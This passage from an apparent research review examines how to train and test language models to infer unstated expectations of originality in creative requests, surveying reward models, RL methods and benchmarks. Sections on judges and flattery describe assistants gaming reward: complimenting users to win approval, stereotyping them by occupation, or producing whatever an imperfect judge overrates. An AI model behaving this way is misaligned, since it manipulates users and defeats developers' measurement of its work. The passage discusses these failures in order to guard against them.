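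A shortage of factual questions could explain this, since GPT-4o classed 5,535 of the 10,000 requests as creative writing. But when the researchers sampled another collection more evenly across task types, the model still gave 3.68 different answers. Negative scores from the reward model could also be a cause. The original Llama's answers to these questions averaged −0.95. If an answer scores −1 and agrees with all the others, multiplying by 1 minus diversity leaves it at −1, while an answer that disagrees with all of them gets 0, so the reward favors disagreement. Jain and colleagues don't mention rescaling the scores to prevent this. Negative scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because training for quality alone didn't involve this multiplication.

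Agreement between answers is also a poor measure of accuracy here. The original Llama answered consistently but got only about 3% of the hard factual questions right.

The gains on creative writing also have a caveat, because GPT-4o both supplied the training signal and counted the different answers afterwards. The larger limitation is that the reward depends on the type of task, so this training would push the model toward variety in an office card as much as in a contest poem. A model has to infer from the context whether the user wants originality.

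### Training on implied meaning

Developers can train that skill directly. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) used questions with indirect answers. For example, the model has to decide whether "Can birds fly?" means yes or no as a reply to "Can you make a cake?" The dataset has about 66,000 examples, each with the correct reading, the wrong one, and written reasoning for both. GPT-4o mini wrote the correct reasoning. When asked to defend the wrong reading, it usually argued for the right one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for plausible mistakes.

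The researchers trained three small models in two ways: supervised training on the correct examples, and DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. They used each method with and without the reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

| Model | Supervised, without and with reasoning | DPO, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.8, then 82.3 | 67.9, then 81.9 |
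| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.4, then 78.4 | 80.8, then 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.2, then 93.3 | 88.5, then 84.2 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report that adding the reasoning raised scores by an average of 11.12 percentage points. More than half of that gain comes from Llama's supervised training, where the version without reasoning scored below the untrained model's 56.5. Without that comparison, the average gain is about 6 points. But the content of the reasoning does matter. When the researchers substituted the mistaken reasoning, some scores after supervised training fell to about 2.

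They also tested Gemma on tasks it hadn't been trained on, such as working out what a sentence takes for granted or what a word like "that" refers to. Models trained with reasoning beat those trained without it by 16.10 points on average, but a weak comparison again inflates the figure. On the test of what words refer to, the model scored 4 after supervised training without reasoning and 69 after training with reasoning. On figurative language, the best version scored 62.3, compared with 59.0 for the untrained model.

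Such training is not proven to help a model recognize an unstated expectation of originality. Every example was labeled yes or no, and someone who answers a question with "Can birds fly?" certainly means something by it, but a user who asks for a poem may not mean anything about originality. The assistant must also act on what it infers. Gemma sometimes failed to do this even in these short exercises, where 29% of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning. In one, it noted that a person with "a number of things to do this weekend" had several activities planned, but concluded that they had no big plans. An assistant could similarly notice that a poem is for a contest and still write about warm bread.

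Larger models may need less of this training. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 93.1 without it, about the same as the best small model after training. Prompting can also help. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and tested models on 520 questions about irony, metaphor, polite lies and similar cases. Accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts, and GPT-4o rose above the human average. A model trained to infer expectations of originality is therefore worth comparing with an untrained one that has a paragraph on the subject in its prompt.

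### Reward models that use the context

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that changes with the context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of more than 20,000 judgments in which changing the context reverses which of two answers is better. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer discusses vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition. A reward model that ignores the context will be right only half the time.

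Pitis and colleagues wrote the contexts in two forms. One states the criterion, such as using verified nutritional facts. The other describes the student's situation, and the reader has to infer the criterion from it.

| Judge | Context states the criterion | Context describes the situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on the dataset | 98.5% | 96.2% |
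| People (100 samples) | 97% | 95% |

The untrained models lost 12 to 15 points when they had to infer the criterion, which is what an unstated expectation requires. Training nearly removed the gap. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts under instructions that favored clear cases, so real users' hints are probably harder to interpret.

Pitis and colleagues also prove that a reward model's error can't exceed the sum of two parts:

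error ≤ error in comparing the answers in the true context + change in the comparison caused by assuming the wrong context

Suppose a fresh poem is 2 points better than a stock one for a contest and 1 point worse for a greeting card. A reward model estimates these differences as 1.8 and −1.1. If it mistakes the contest for a greeting card, it gives −1.1 when the correct value is 2, an error of 3.1. Misjudging the poems accounts for 0.2 of that error, and misjudging the context accounts for the other 2.9. Another thousand comparisons of poems would therefore help this model less than better information about what the poems are for.

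A user's earlier choices can supply some of that information. Pitis and colleagues simulated five users with different tastes and had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each from some of their choices. Without a profile, the trained reward model correctly predicted a user's later choices 53% of the time. A profile based on two choices raised this to 64%, one based on 32 choices to 76%, and the true profile to 80%.

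*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to infer the criterion from example comparisons and to represent its remaining uncertainty. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that reward models don't reliably learn a user's preferences from past comparisons in the prompt, and proposes training them further at the time of use. Either method might help an assistant learn that a particular user likes unusual imagery. But past choices can't replace evidence about the current request, because a user who always picks the more unusual poem may still want a plain one for an office card.

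### Learning when to ask

If the context doesn't settle what the user wants, the assistant can ask. Ordinary preference training discourages this, because a judge who sees one reply at a time will usually prefer a finished poem to a question about it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation turns out. GPT-4o mini plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. After each possible reply, the two continue for a few turns, and the reward is the average over these continuations of

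success at the hidden goal − a penalty for length + a judge's score for engagement

A question makes the conversation longer, so asking one is worthwhile only if the answer improves the result enough or the judge finds the exchange engaging.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and used fewer words. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

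Training for originality also needs a hidden goal, but Wu and colleagues' measure of success on documents would work against originality. The simulated user's goal was one of 100 existing articles from the publishing site Medium, and the score measured how closely the final wording matched that article. An assistant that helped the user write something more original would have scored lower. The engagement score would also be a problem, because the assistant could raise it by asking questions that don't improve the poem.

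Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, got models to ask better questions without changing the models' parameters. They used solved examples to generate a checklist of what a good request should specify, and added it to the models' instructions. On programming problems with incomplete descriptions, this raised the success rate by about 33 percentage points after ten turns. Programmers can usually supply a missing detail when asked, such as whether a list should keep its order, but someone who hasn't thought about whether a poem should be original may not have an answer.

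### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have tested separately, mostly for other purposes.

1. Choose a request, such as "write a birthday poem for my colleague", and keep its wording fixed.
2. Draw an intent label. A full label would say what should be new and compared with what, such as "fresh images, compared with greeting cards, in ordinary rhyme". The calculations below use only "new" and "standard".
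3. Have a language model write a context that fits the label without stating it, such as earlier messages, a pasted document or a description of the app. Then have it write a context for the opposite label. Include some examples with no cue.
4. Give the assistant the context and the request, but not the label, and have it produce several replies. Each can be one poem, two poems or a question. If it is a question, a simulated user who knows the label answers it, and the assistant continues.
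5. Give a judge the label, the reference set and the finished work. The judge scores quality (Q), novelty compared with the reference set (N) and departure from convention (D), each from 0 to 1.
6. Calculate the reward and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Step 3 uses the reversed pairs from Pitis and colleagues, so that a model can't do well by ignoring the context. Step 4 uses the hidden goal from Wu and colleagues. The judge in step 5 is given the label in plain words because models compare answers more accurately when they have the criterion than when they have to infer it. Before step 1, developers could also train the assistant on examples with written reasoning, as Sravanthi and colleagues did. For the office card, the reasoning might be that a dozen people will sign it and most will expect familiar verse.

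The reward depends on the label:

if the user wanted something new: R = Q + a × N

if the user wanted the standard thing: R = Q − b × D

Here a and b set how much originality counts in each case, and developers should choose them to match the harm each error does. N and D can differ for the same poem. For example, a word-for-word copy of a little-known free-verse poem has an N of 0 if the reference set includes the original, but a high D for a user who expected rhyme.

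### What the model learns when it has no cue

For example, suppose two birthday poems both have a quality score Q of 0.8. The fresh one scores 0.7 for both novelty and departure from convention, and the stock one scores 0.1 for both. With a = 2 and b = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| | User wanted something new | User wanted the standard thing |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh poem | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Stock poem | 1.0 | 0.7 |

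The assistant doesn't see the label, so it can't adapt the poem to it. The most it can do is choose the reply with the highest average reward over all the users who would produce the same context and request. If p is the share of those users who want something new, that average is

Q + p × a × N − (1 − p) × b × D

Without any cue, the average is over everyone who makes this request, so p is the base rate. If 40% of them want something new, the fresh poem scores 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.94, and the stock poem scores 0.82. At a base rate of 20%, the fresh poem scores 0.52 and the stock poem 0.76. The scores are equal at a base rate of one third, which is b / (a + b), the threshold derived earlier from the losses for the two errors.

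At a base rate of 40%, a fresh poem has a higher average reward than a stock one for every user who gives no cue, so the model should learn to write a fresh poem nearly every time, rather than for only 40% of these users.

This changes if the assistant can offer both poems. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that variety is the rational response to uncertainty about the reward, and trains models with a range of possible rewards instead of a bonus for diversity. In the birthday example, a user who gets both poems can take the one that suits them. At a base rate of 40%, the expected reward for offering both is 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.30, which is 0.36 more than for the fresh poem alone. At 90%, the gain is only 0.06. If having to read a second poem lowers the reward by 0.1, the assistant should offer both in the first case and only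 the fresh one in the second. A model trained with this penalty would learn to offer both only when the context is unclear.

The training algorithm that DARLING modifies could spoil this result. It subtracts the average reward for a group of replies from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with equal numbers of fresh and stock poems, the fresh ones would get +1 if the user wanted something new and −1 if not, whatever the values of a and b. At a base rate of 40%, the fresh poem would then average −0.2, and training would favor the stock poem even though its average reward is lower. The threshold would rise from one third to one half. For indemnity clauses, where unwanted originality might do 50 times the harm, the model would start inventing when the probability that the user wanted originality reached 50%, instead of 98%.

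*ExTra* (2026), which rewards novelty in reasoning problems, warns of a similar distortion and adds its novelty bonus after this scaling. Applying a × N and b × D after the scaling would preserve the difference between the two harms.

### Contexts that give the label away

A language model asked to write a context for someone who wants a new poem may write "I'm looking for something really original". An assistant trained on that context would learn to notice the word "original", which it can already do.

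Richter and colleagues had a similar problem. To generate their checklists, they used a model that rewrote vague requests with the correct answer in view, and they had to stop it from copying that answer into the request. They measured copying as

leak = answer sequences that the new request added / answer sequences missing from the old request

where the sequences are short runs of characters. They discarded requests with too high a score, along with any that contained phrases such as "The final answer is". If none passed, they used the original request. For intent labels, developers could compare each context with a list of ways to say that one wants something new or standard.

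Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses paraphrases. It would also miss a word that reveals the label without stating it. If every context about a contest has the label "new", the assistant can predict the label just by spotting the word "contest". Developers can detect this by training a simple program to predict the label from individual words. If the program does nearly as well as people who read the whole context, the data needs exceptions, such as a contest for the most sentimental greeting-card verse, or a birthday card for an editor who hates birthday cards.

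### Judges that reward oddity

The reward above has a serious flaw when the user wants something new. If a is 2, nonsense with a quality of 0.1 and a novelty of 1 scores 2.1, almost as much as the fresh poem. A judge that slightly overrated the nonsense would score it above the poem.

ExTra avoids this in reasoning problems by giving the novelty bonus only to correct solutions. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same, and compares each correct solution only with other correct solutions to the same problem. Poems can't be checked for correctness, but developers could withhold the bonus from those below a minimum quality score. If the minimum were 0.6, the nonsense would earn only 0.1.

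*Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies quality by diversity and, optionally, by how much the answer differs from a reference model's answers. One version first converts quality to a number between 0 and 1 that falls steeply when quality is below a chosen threshold. This makes it hard for a bad answer to score well by being novel, and it removes the negative scores that may have caused problems in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

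These safeguards depend on an accurate quality score. The models that Saakyan and colleagues tested were poor at finding phrases that didn't fit their context, so expert readers should check the judge by grading a sample of the poems. They should do this throughout training, because the assistant will gradually learn to write whatever the judge overrates.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* measures novelty against a fixed earlier version of the model, so that the target doesn't drift as the model changes. But an assistant that only has to differ from that version could drop its usual river metaphors and copy another writer's glacier metaphor instead. For poems, the reference set should therefore also include published work and stock phrases.

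Judges can also ignore the label. Pitis and colleagues told models that they were looking for bad examples and that poor answers should get high ratings. On one set of comparisons, Llama 3 8B Instruct still preferred the normally better answer 86.5% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 31% of the time. A judge like that Llama model might reward a striking poem even when the label is "standard". Developers can test for this by showing a judge the same two poems under each label, and can reject the judge if its preference doesn't change.

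### Base rates that don't match real users

Writing two contexts for every request, one where the user wants something new and one where they don't, makes the two labels equally common. Few groups of real users would be split so evenly. Suppose a cue is twice as common among users who want something new. An assistant trained on the balanced data will learn that a user who gives the cue has about a 67% chance of wanting something new. If only 10% of real users want something new, the correct figure is about 18%. If writing a standard poem for a user who wanted a fresh one is twice as bad as the opposite mistake, the assistant should write a fresh poem only when that chance is above about 33%. It would therefore write a fresh poem when it should write a standard one.

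Developers can keep the paired contexts and correct this by weighting the examples. If 10% of real requests call for something new, each "new" example should count 0.2 times and each "standard" example 1.8 times. The examples without a cue need the same correction, since they teach the model what to do by default.

The real rate is harder to find. Jain and colleagues' WildChat sample shows how common creative writing requests are, but not how many of the users making them wanted something new. To find out, developers would have to survey users of each product before showing them any output, and repeat the survey after each major change to the assistant.

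### Flattering guesses about taste

If the judge grades the whole reply, an assistant can earn reward by complimenting the user. It might introduce a strange poem with "someone with your eye won't want a cliché", and a simulated user may approve the poem because of the compliment. The assistant could also learn to assume that anyone who mentions a literature degree wants experimental verse. This is harder to detect because the user may be pleased by the assumption and not object.

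Developers can prevent the first problem by removing remarks about the user before the judge sees the work, and by having the judge grade the work against the label drawn at the start rather than how pleased the user sounds.

Solving the second problem requires training examples in which people's backgrounds don't match what they want, such as a prize-winning poet who wants four plain lines for her nephew's card and an accountant who is tired of the verses on shop-bought cards. Developers can then swap the two occupations without changing anything else. If the person now described as a poet gets a stranger poem than before, or the person now described as an accountant gets a blander one, the assistant is still guessing from the occupation.

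## Testing whether a model draws the inference

Developers who train an assistant to infer when a user wants something new need to know whether it does so in conversations unlike the ones it trained on. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The nearest evidence comes from tests of related abilities, such as working out what a speaker implies, and from experiments on how much models' output changes when someone tells them to be creative.

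### The same remark in different situations

In 2022, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understood indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", which means "no." They found that a model's ability to do this depended heavily on how developers had fine-tuned it. GPT-4 later came close to human accuracy, and those results are now mostly of historical interest. Each exchange in the test also had only one correct reading, whereas an assistant that infers expectations of originality has to read the same words differently in different contexts.

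*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested this by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation. A father who sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game means that she should stop and do it. A teaching assistant who asks the same question after noticing that they posted the wrong assignment means that they didn't want anyone to do it. The model has to choose among five interpretations. The wrong ones would be reasonable in other situations, so a model can't do well by always choosing what people usually mean by the question.

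GPT-4o wrote the situations, and 62 people checked them. The researchers kept 819 cases in which at least four of five people chose the same interpretation, then tested 12 models on 400 difficult ones. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5 62% and GPT-5 Nano 45%, while people averaged 88%.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren chose the difficult cases partly because models had disagreed with people about them, and keeping only cases people agreed on raises the human score. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82%.

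The models' mistakes are more relevant to originality than their scores, because the models often read too much into a detail. In one case, a parent who has ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People thought the parent wanted the volume down, but one model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music." An assistant that makes this kind of mistake might notice that a user once took a poetry class and write them a birthday verse that confuses them. Extra instructions on how to interpret the speaker raised GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73% but made little difference to larger models.

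### What a model gains from knowing the intent

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) examined whether people notice when a reply takes implied intent into account. They wrote 30 prompts, each implying that the user wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. They classed "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" as a request for guidance, although it contains no question.

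In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the prompts into these types. GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30 prompts and GPT-4 on 22. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, about what guessing would achieve. People also disagreed with one another, and on the most ambiguous prompt only 43% of them chose the most common answer.

In the second experiment, models answered each prompt with and without a short definition of the implied intent in their instructions. The 84 participants saw one reply at a time and rated it from 1 to 5. Replies written with the definition got higher ratings for relevance and quality. Quality ratings rose by 0.40 points for prompts that implied a wish for guidance and 0.33 for those that expressed a feeling. For prompts that implied a wish for information, the increase was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

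In the third, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies and chose the one written with the definition 68% of the time. Hota and Jokinen picked these pairs from cases where the earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the preference may be weaker for typical replies.

In the last two experiments, the researchers supplied the intent, so the results show what users gain when a model knows it, not whether a model can infer it. Before training a model, developers could run the same kind of experiment for originality by telling an assistant which users want something new and checking whether those users like its replies better. If they don't, teaching the assistant to infer the expectation would achieve little.

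### Requirements that users don't state

In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), an AI agent has to act on a request on a simulated iPhone. In one of the 205 scenarios, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. The agent has to connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio and center the balance, because otherwise each person would hear only part of the sound, or hear it too quietly. The user mentions neither audio setting, but the agent can find both by looking.

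An agent passes only if it meets every requirement. Of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro did best, passing 48.3% of scenarios, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5%. Agents that met only some of the requirements often missed the others because they acted without checking the calendar, the settings or other available information. An assistant that writes a poem without looking at the earlier conversation makes a similar mistake.

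Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the pass rate doesn't mean that models miss half of what users leave out. They also didn't let agents ask the user questions. And people's expectations vary more when they ask for a birthday poem than when they share a pair of earphones, since nearly everyone sharing earphones wants to hear the podcast.

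Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied requests to research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their questions after reading an agent's answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of these final questions, 45% added details about scope (such as a period or region), 37% added technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer. Some added more than one of these.

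The researchers then removed these kinds of information from questions in existing benchmarks and tested three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. A judge scored each report against the original question. Removing scope or obscuring technical terms usually lowered scores significantly. Removing preferences lowered them less, often not significantly.

Unstated expectations of originality may still matter. Wen and colleagues use "preferences" to mean criteria, comparisons and formats, such as a request to compare the strengths and weaknesses of some plugins. Only 150 of the altered questions lacked a preference, while 477 lacked scope information, so an effect of the same size would have been harder to detect for preferences. The scores also mostly measured whether a report covered the right content, so a report that covered everything could score well even if it proposed a research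 idea from three years ago.

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they tended to state an assumption and continue instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which are also the hardest to fill correctly by guessing.

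In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of unstated information by rewriting 653 questions about images from Korean online communities to include what the user had left out. For example, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" became a question that named the game and the quest. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% on the original questions to 57.6% on the rewritten ones, and GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%.

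These gains came partly from GPT-5.1, which used web search to write the new versions and described what was in the image, so the smaller model no longer had to recognize the dragons. A similar comparison for originality should state only that the user wants original work, without suggesting any original ideas.

### Telling a model to be creative

*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared standard prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for creativity. Every model tested this way scored higher on storytelling with the creativity prompts. Another model judged the stories, and the score averaged its ratings for usefulness, originality and surprise. But the published story instructions ask for fresh imagery and a non-obvious turn, so they already included much of what the judge scored.

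Most models' creativity scores also rose on programming problems, but QwQ-32B's fell. He et al. suggest that the instruction pushed the model toward unusual but unreliable solutions. Their example doesn't fit this explanation well. The task was to find one letter in a long string that doubles in length at each step. Without the creative instruction, QwQ-32B correctly located the letter without building the string, but with the instruction, it built the whole string and failed. Building the string is the more obvious approach, so the failure may have had little to do with creativity.

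In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten different prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers per prompt from each model. A program scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5. The table gives averages across the models.

| Prompt | Originality | Ideas per answer |
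|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 3.49 | 58 |
| Warning to avoid generic ideas | 3.81 | 24 |
| Advice to think across different fields | 3.88 | 55 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20 |

Two of these prompts produced much shorter lists. That could raise average originality by leaving out weaker ideas, even if the best ideas were no more original. But the advice to think across fields raised originality by about as much and barely shortened the lists, so shorter lists don't fully explain the gains.

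The effect varied greatly between models. Describing the model as the most creative person on the planet raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51. Even the basic request asked for "original and creative ideas", so the experiment compares weaker and stronger explicit requests and doesn't show what models do when a request leaves originality unmentioned.

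Other evidence suggests that models can do more than a simple instruction reveals. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) cites an experiment in which instructions raised novelty only from 3.78 to 4.05, and describes a model that stayed conventional when told "Be radically original". *Creative Priming* trained a small model to write a short text to accompany each request. Adding this text made four commercial models give 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with quality at least as good.

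If a model's responses become much more original after an explicit instruction to be original, the model was capable of more originality than it first showed. It may have missed an unstated expectation, or the user may not have had one. Someone who asks what to do with a plastic bottle, for example, may have wanted a practical suggestion and been happy with a planter. A small increase is also ambiguous, because the model may already have been as original as the user hoped, or it may be unable to do better. To show that a model missed an expectation, researchers need evidence that the user had one and that the context conveyed it.

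### A direct test

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to varying what a request implies. They wrote 81 design briefs and added adjectives that were traditional, atypical or surprising for the subject. The choice of adjective significantly affected the ideas that five models produced. But the adjectives changed the request itself, and even the control prompt asked for "diverse and creative solutions".

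The following test is a proposal. It keeps a request such as "write a four-line birthday poem for my colleague" fixed and presents it in three ways:

1. With a neutral context. Earlier in the conversation, the user booked a room for the party.
2. With a context that implies originality. The user booked the room and mentioned that everyone recognized last year's verse from a shop-bought card.
3. With the neutral context and an explicit demand. The user adds that the poem must be original and must not resemble a greeting card.

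The three contexts should be about equally long, so that length doesn't explain any difference. Judges then score each poem's novelty against the same greeting-card verses, without knowing which context it came from. The main score is the share of the explicit effect that implication alone produces:

share = (implied − neutral) / (explicit − neutral)

If average novelty is 0.30 with the neutral context, 0.45 with the implied one and 0.60 with the explicit demand, the share is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.30), or one half. This means the hint about last year's card raised novelty half as much as the direct demand did. A share of 0 means the assistant ignored the hint, and a share of 1 means it responded as strongly as to the demand. The share can exceed 1, since the story about last year's card may help the assistant more than the word "original" does.

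The share can mislead when researchers report it alone, as three invented assistants illustrate.

| Assistant | Neutral | Implied | Explicit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to hints | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Original with everyone | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Barely original even on demand | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The assistant that is original with everyone has the lowest share, yet it almost fully satisfies users who hint that they want originality. The barely original assistant has the same share as the one that responds to hints, but its poems would disappoint nearly everyone who wanted originality. Researchers should therefore report all three averages.

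The share also becomes unreliable when the explicit demand has little effect. Suppose the novelty of individual poems has a standard deviation of 0.15. With 225 poems in each condition, each average has a standard error of 0.01. For the assistant that responds to hints, the share has a standard error of about 0.04. For the one that is barely original, the effect of the demand is only 0.02, barely larger than its measurement error, so the estimated share could take almost any value.

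This problem may be common. The small OLMo model that Padmakumar and colleagues tested barely changed when asked for novelty. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) found that prompts to borrow from an unrelated field made people's ideas more original but, on average, did little for models. When a model responds this little, researchers should report that the demand had no clear effect and leave out the share.

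For the same reason, researchers should add up the differences across requests before dividing. Suppose hints and demands produce differences of 0.15 and 0.30 on one request, and 0.02 and 0.01 on another. The separate shares are 0.5 and 2. Their average, 1.25, makes the assistant look more responsive to hints than to demands. The combined share is 0.17 / 0.31, or about 0.55.

The score also depends on how the explicit demand is worded. If a better wording raised novelty under that demand from 0.60 to 0.75, the first assistant's share would fall from one half to one third, although its response to the hint hadn't changed. Everyone who uses the test should therefore use the same wording. Judges should also check quality, so that an assistant can't raise its score by answering a hint with nonsense.

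### Requests that should stay standard

An assistant could get a high share by treating almost any remark as a hint. The test therefore needs requests for which originality would be a mistake, and three kinds cover most of the danger:

- Factual requests, such as "what does 'escrow' mean?" A false alarm is an invented or misleading definition.
- Editing requests, such as correcting six spelling mistakes in a poem. A false alarm is any other change to the poem.
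- Template requests, such as the usual confidentiality clause. A false alarm is a change to the standard terms that the user didn't ask for.

Each request should appear once on its own and once after an hour of creative work. A user who has been writing a comic novel and then asks what "escrow" means still wants the ordinary definition. If the assistant makes more mistakes after the creative work, it has carried the expectation of originality over to a request that doesn't call for it.

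Researchers should report false alarms alongside missed expectations. Suppose 20 out of 100 requests call for something new. An assistant that recognizes 80% of these but wrongly varies its answers to 5% of the others misses four expectations and gives four users unwanted originality. Another that recognizes 90% but wrongly varies its answers to 40% of the others misses two expectations and gives 32 users unwanted originality. The second assistant would score higher on a test that contained only requests for poems, names and slogans, because that test wouldn't measure false alarms.

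The test should also deduct a little when the assistant asks a question or offers a second version. Otherwise, an assistant could pass it by offering two versions of everything, including the confidentiality clause.

### "A standard one is fine"

The cancellation test keeps the context about last year's card but adds "a standard one is fine" to the request. If the assistant had inferred a wish for originality, it should now mostly drop that inference. Suppose novelty is 0.30 with the neutral context, 0.45 with the context about last year's card, and 0.33 when the user adds the remark to the latter. The remark has removed 0.12 of the 0.15 increase, or 80%.

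A user who says a standard poem is "fine" may still prefer a fresh one, so the right result isn't necessarily 100%. A second version, "I'd like a standard one", makes that preference less likely and should bring novelty down to the neutral level or below. In both versions, the assistant still shouldn't copy someone's published verse and present it as its own, so judges should check for copying too.

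A model might pass the test by reacting to the word "standard" wherever it appears. Researchers can check for this by adding "I'll print it on standard paper" to the prompt, which should leave the poem as original as before. They should also try a context that removes the expectation of originality, such as the user explaining that their colleague collects the worst verses from shop-bought cards.

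Passing this test would show that the assistant can give up its guess when the user corrects it, which matters in practice whether the expectation was an implicature or only a preference. It wouldn't prove that the user had implied anything, since speakers can also cancel things that aren't implicatures.

### How confident the model should be

A calibration test checks whether the assistant knows how uncertain it is. After reading the request and its context, the model states the probability that the user wants something new. Researchers compare this with what the user said they wanted, using the Brier score:

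Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the user wanted something new and 0 if they wanted the standard thing. Lower scores are better. The table gives four invented cases.

| Request | Probability | User wanted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem for a contest | 0.9 | Something new | 0.01 |
| Verse for an office card | 0.3 | The standard thing | 0.09 |
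| Poem about a grandmother's kitchen | 0.6 | Something new | 0.16 |
| Slogan for a law firm | 0.8 | The standard thing | 0.64 |

The average is 0.225, barely better than the 0.25 a model would score by answering 0.5 every time. The tested model's answers were still on the correct side of 0.5 in three of the four cases. Its confident mistake about the law firm accounts for most of the total. An answer of 0.5 there would have lowered the average to about 0.13.

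Even a perfect model can't reach a score of 0 when users want different things in identical contexts. If 40% of the people who send the same request in the same context want something new, the best answer is 0.4, which gives an average score of 0.24. An answer of 0.9 would average 0.49. These divided cases are useful for testing calibration, so researchers shouldn't discard them the way Arai and Ren discarded questions on which people disagreed.

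Asking the model for the probability that the user expects originality can itself cue the model to be original. Researchers should therefore ask in a separate copy of the conversation and compare the answer with the poem produced in the other copy. A model that answers 0.9 but writes a stock poem has drawn the inference without acting on it, and better calibration wouldn't help its users.

### Who supplies the right answer

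Whoever writes the contexts is the easiest source of correct answers, but writers can misjudge what they have implied. In Arai and Ren's checked cases, the interpretation most people chose matched the one GPT-4o had intended only 67% of the time, and 27% in the hard subset. So if a developer has a model write contexts for someone who wants a new poem, as in the training procedure proposed earlier, many of those contexts could fail to convey that wish.

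Experts can catch some of these mistakes. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had an author revise each scenario and two independent experts check that its requirements reflected shared expectations. They kept only the scenarios that all three approved. They acknowledge that the results may still not represent people of different cultures, ages and technical backgrounds. The risk is greater for originality, because three people who dislike greeting-card verse could all approve a requirement that most card buyers would reject.

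A panel of ordinary readers can judge what a reasonable listener would infer, but only the user can say what they wanted. If four out of five readers infer from the story about last year's card that the user wants a fresh poem, an assistant that writes one has made a sensible inference, even if this user only meant to complain about the printer's choice of verse. Researchers should score the assistant against the panel's answer to measure whether it understood the context, and against the user's answer to measure whether it gave them what they wanted.

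Users should state what they want before seeing any output, because reading a poem can distort their memory of what they wanted. A user who saw a bad stock poem from one assistant and a good one from another might also report different wishes for the same request. The two assistants could then be marked against different answers, which would make the comparison unfair.

In Wen and colleagues' data, junior researchers added preferences after reading an agent's answer, so some of those preferences may have formed only then. The data is useful for predicting what people will ask for next, but it doesn't show which preferences the researchers already had and left out of their first question.

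Researchers can ask users about originality together with length, tone and rhyme, to avoid putting the idea in their minds. They should also ask what the work needs to differ from, since "new to my colleague" and "never published anywhere" require different judges.

### Passing by matching surface cues

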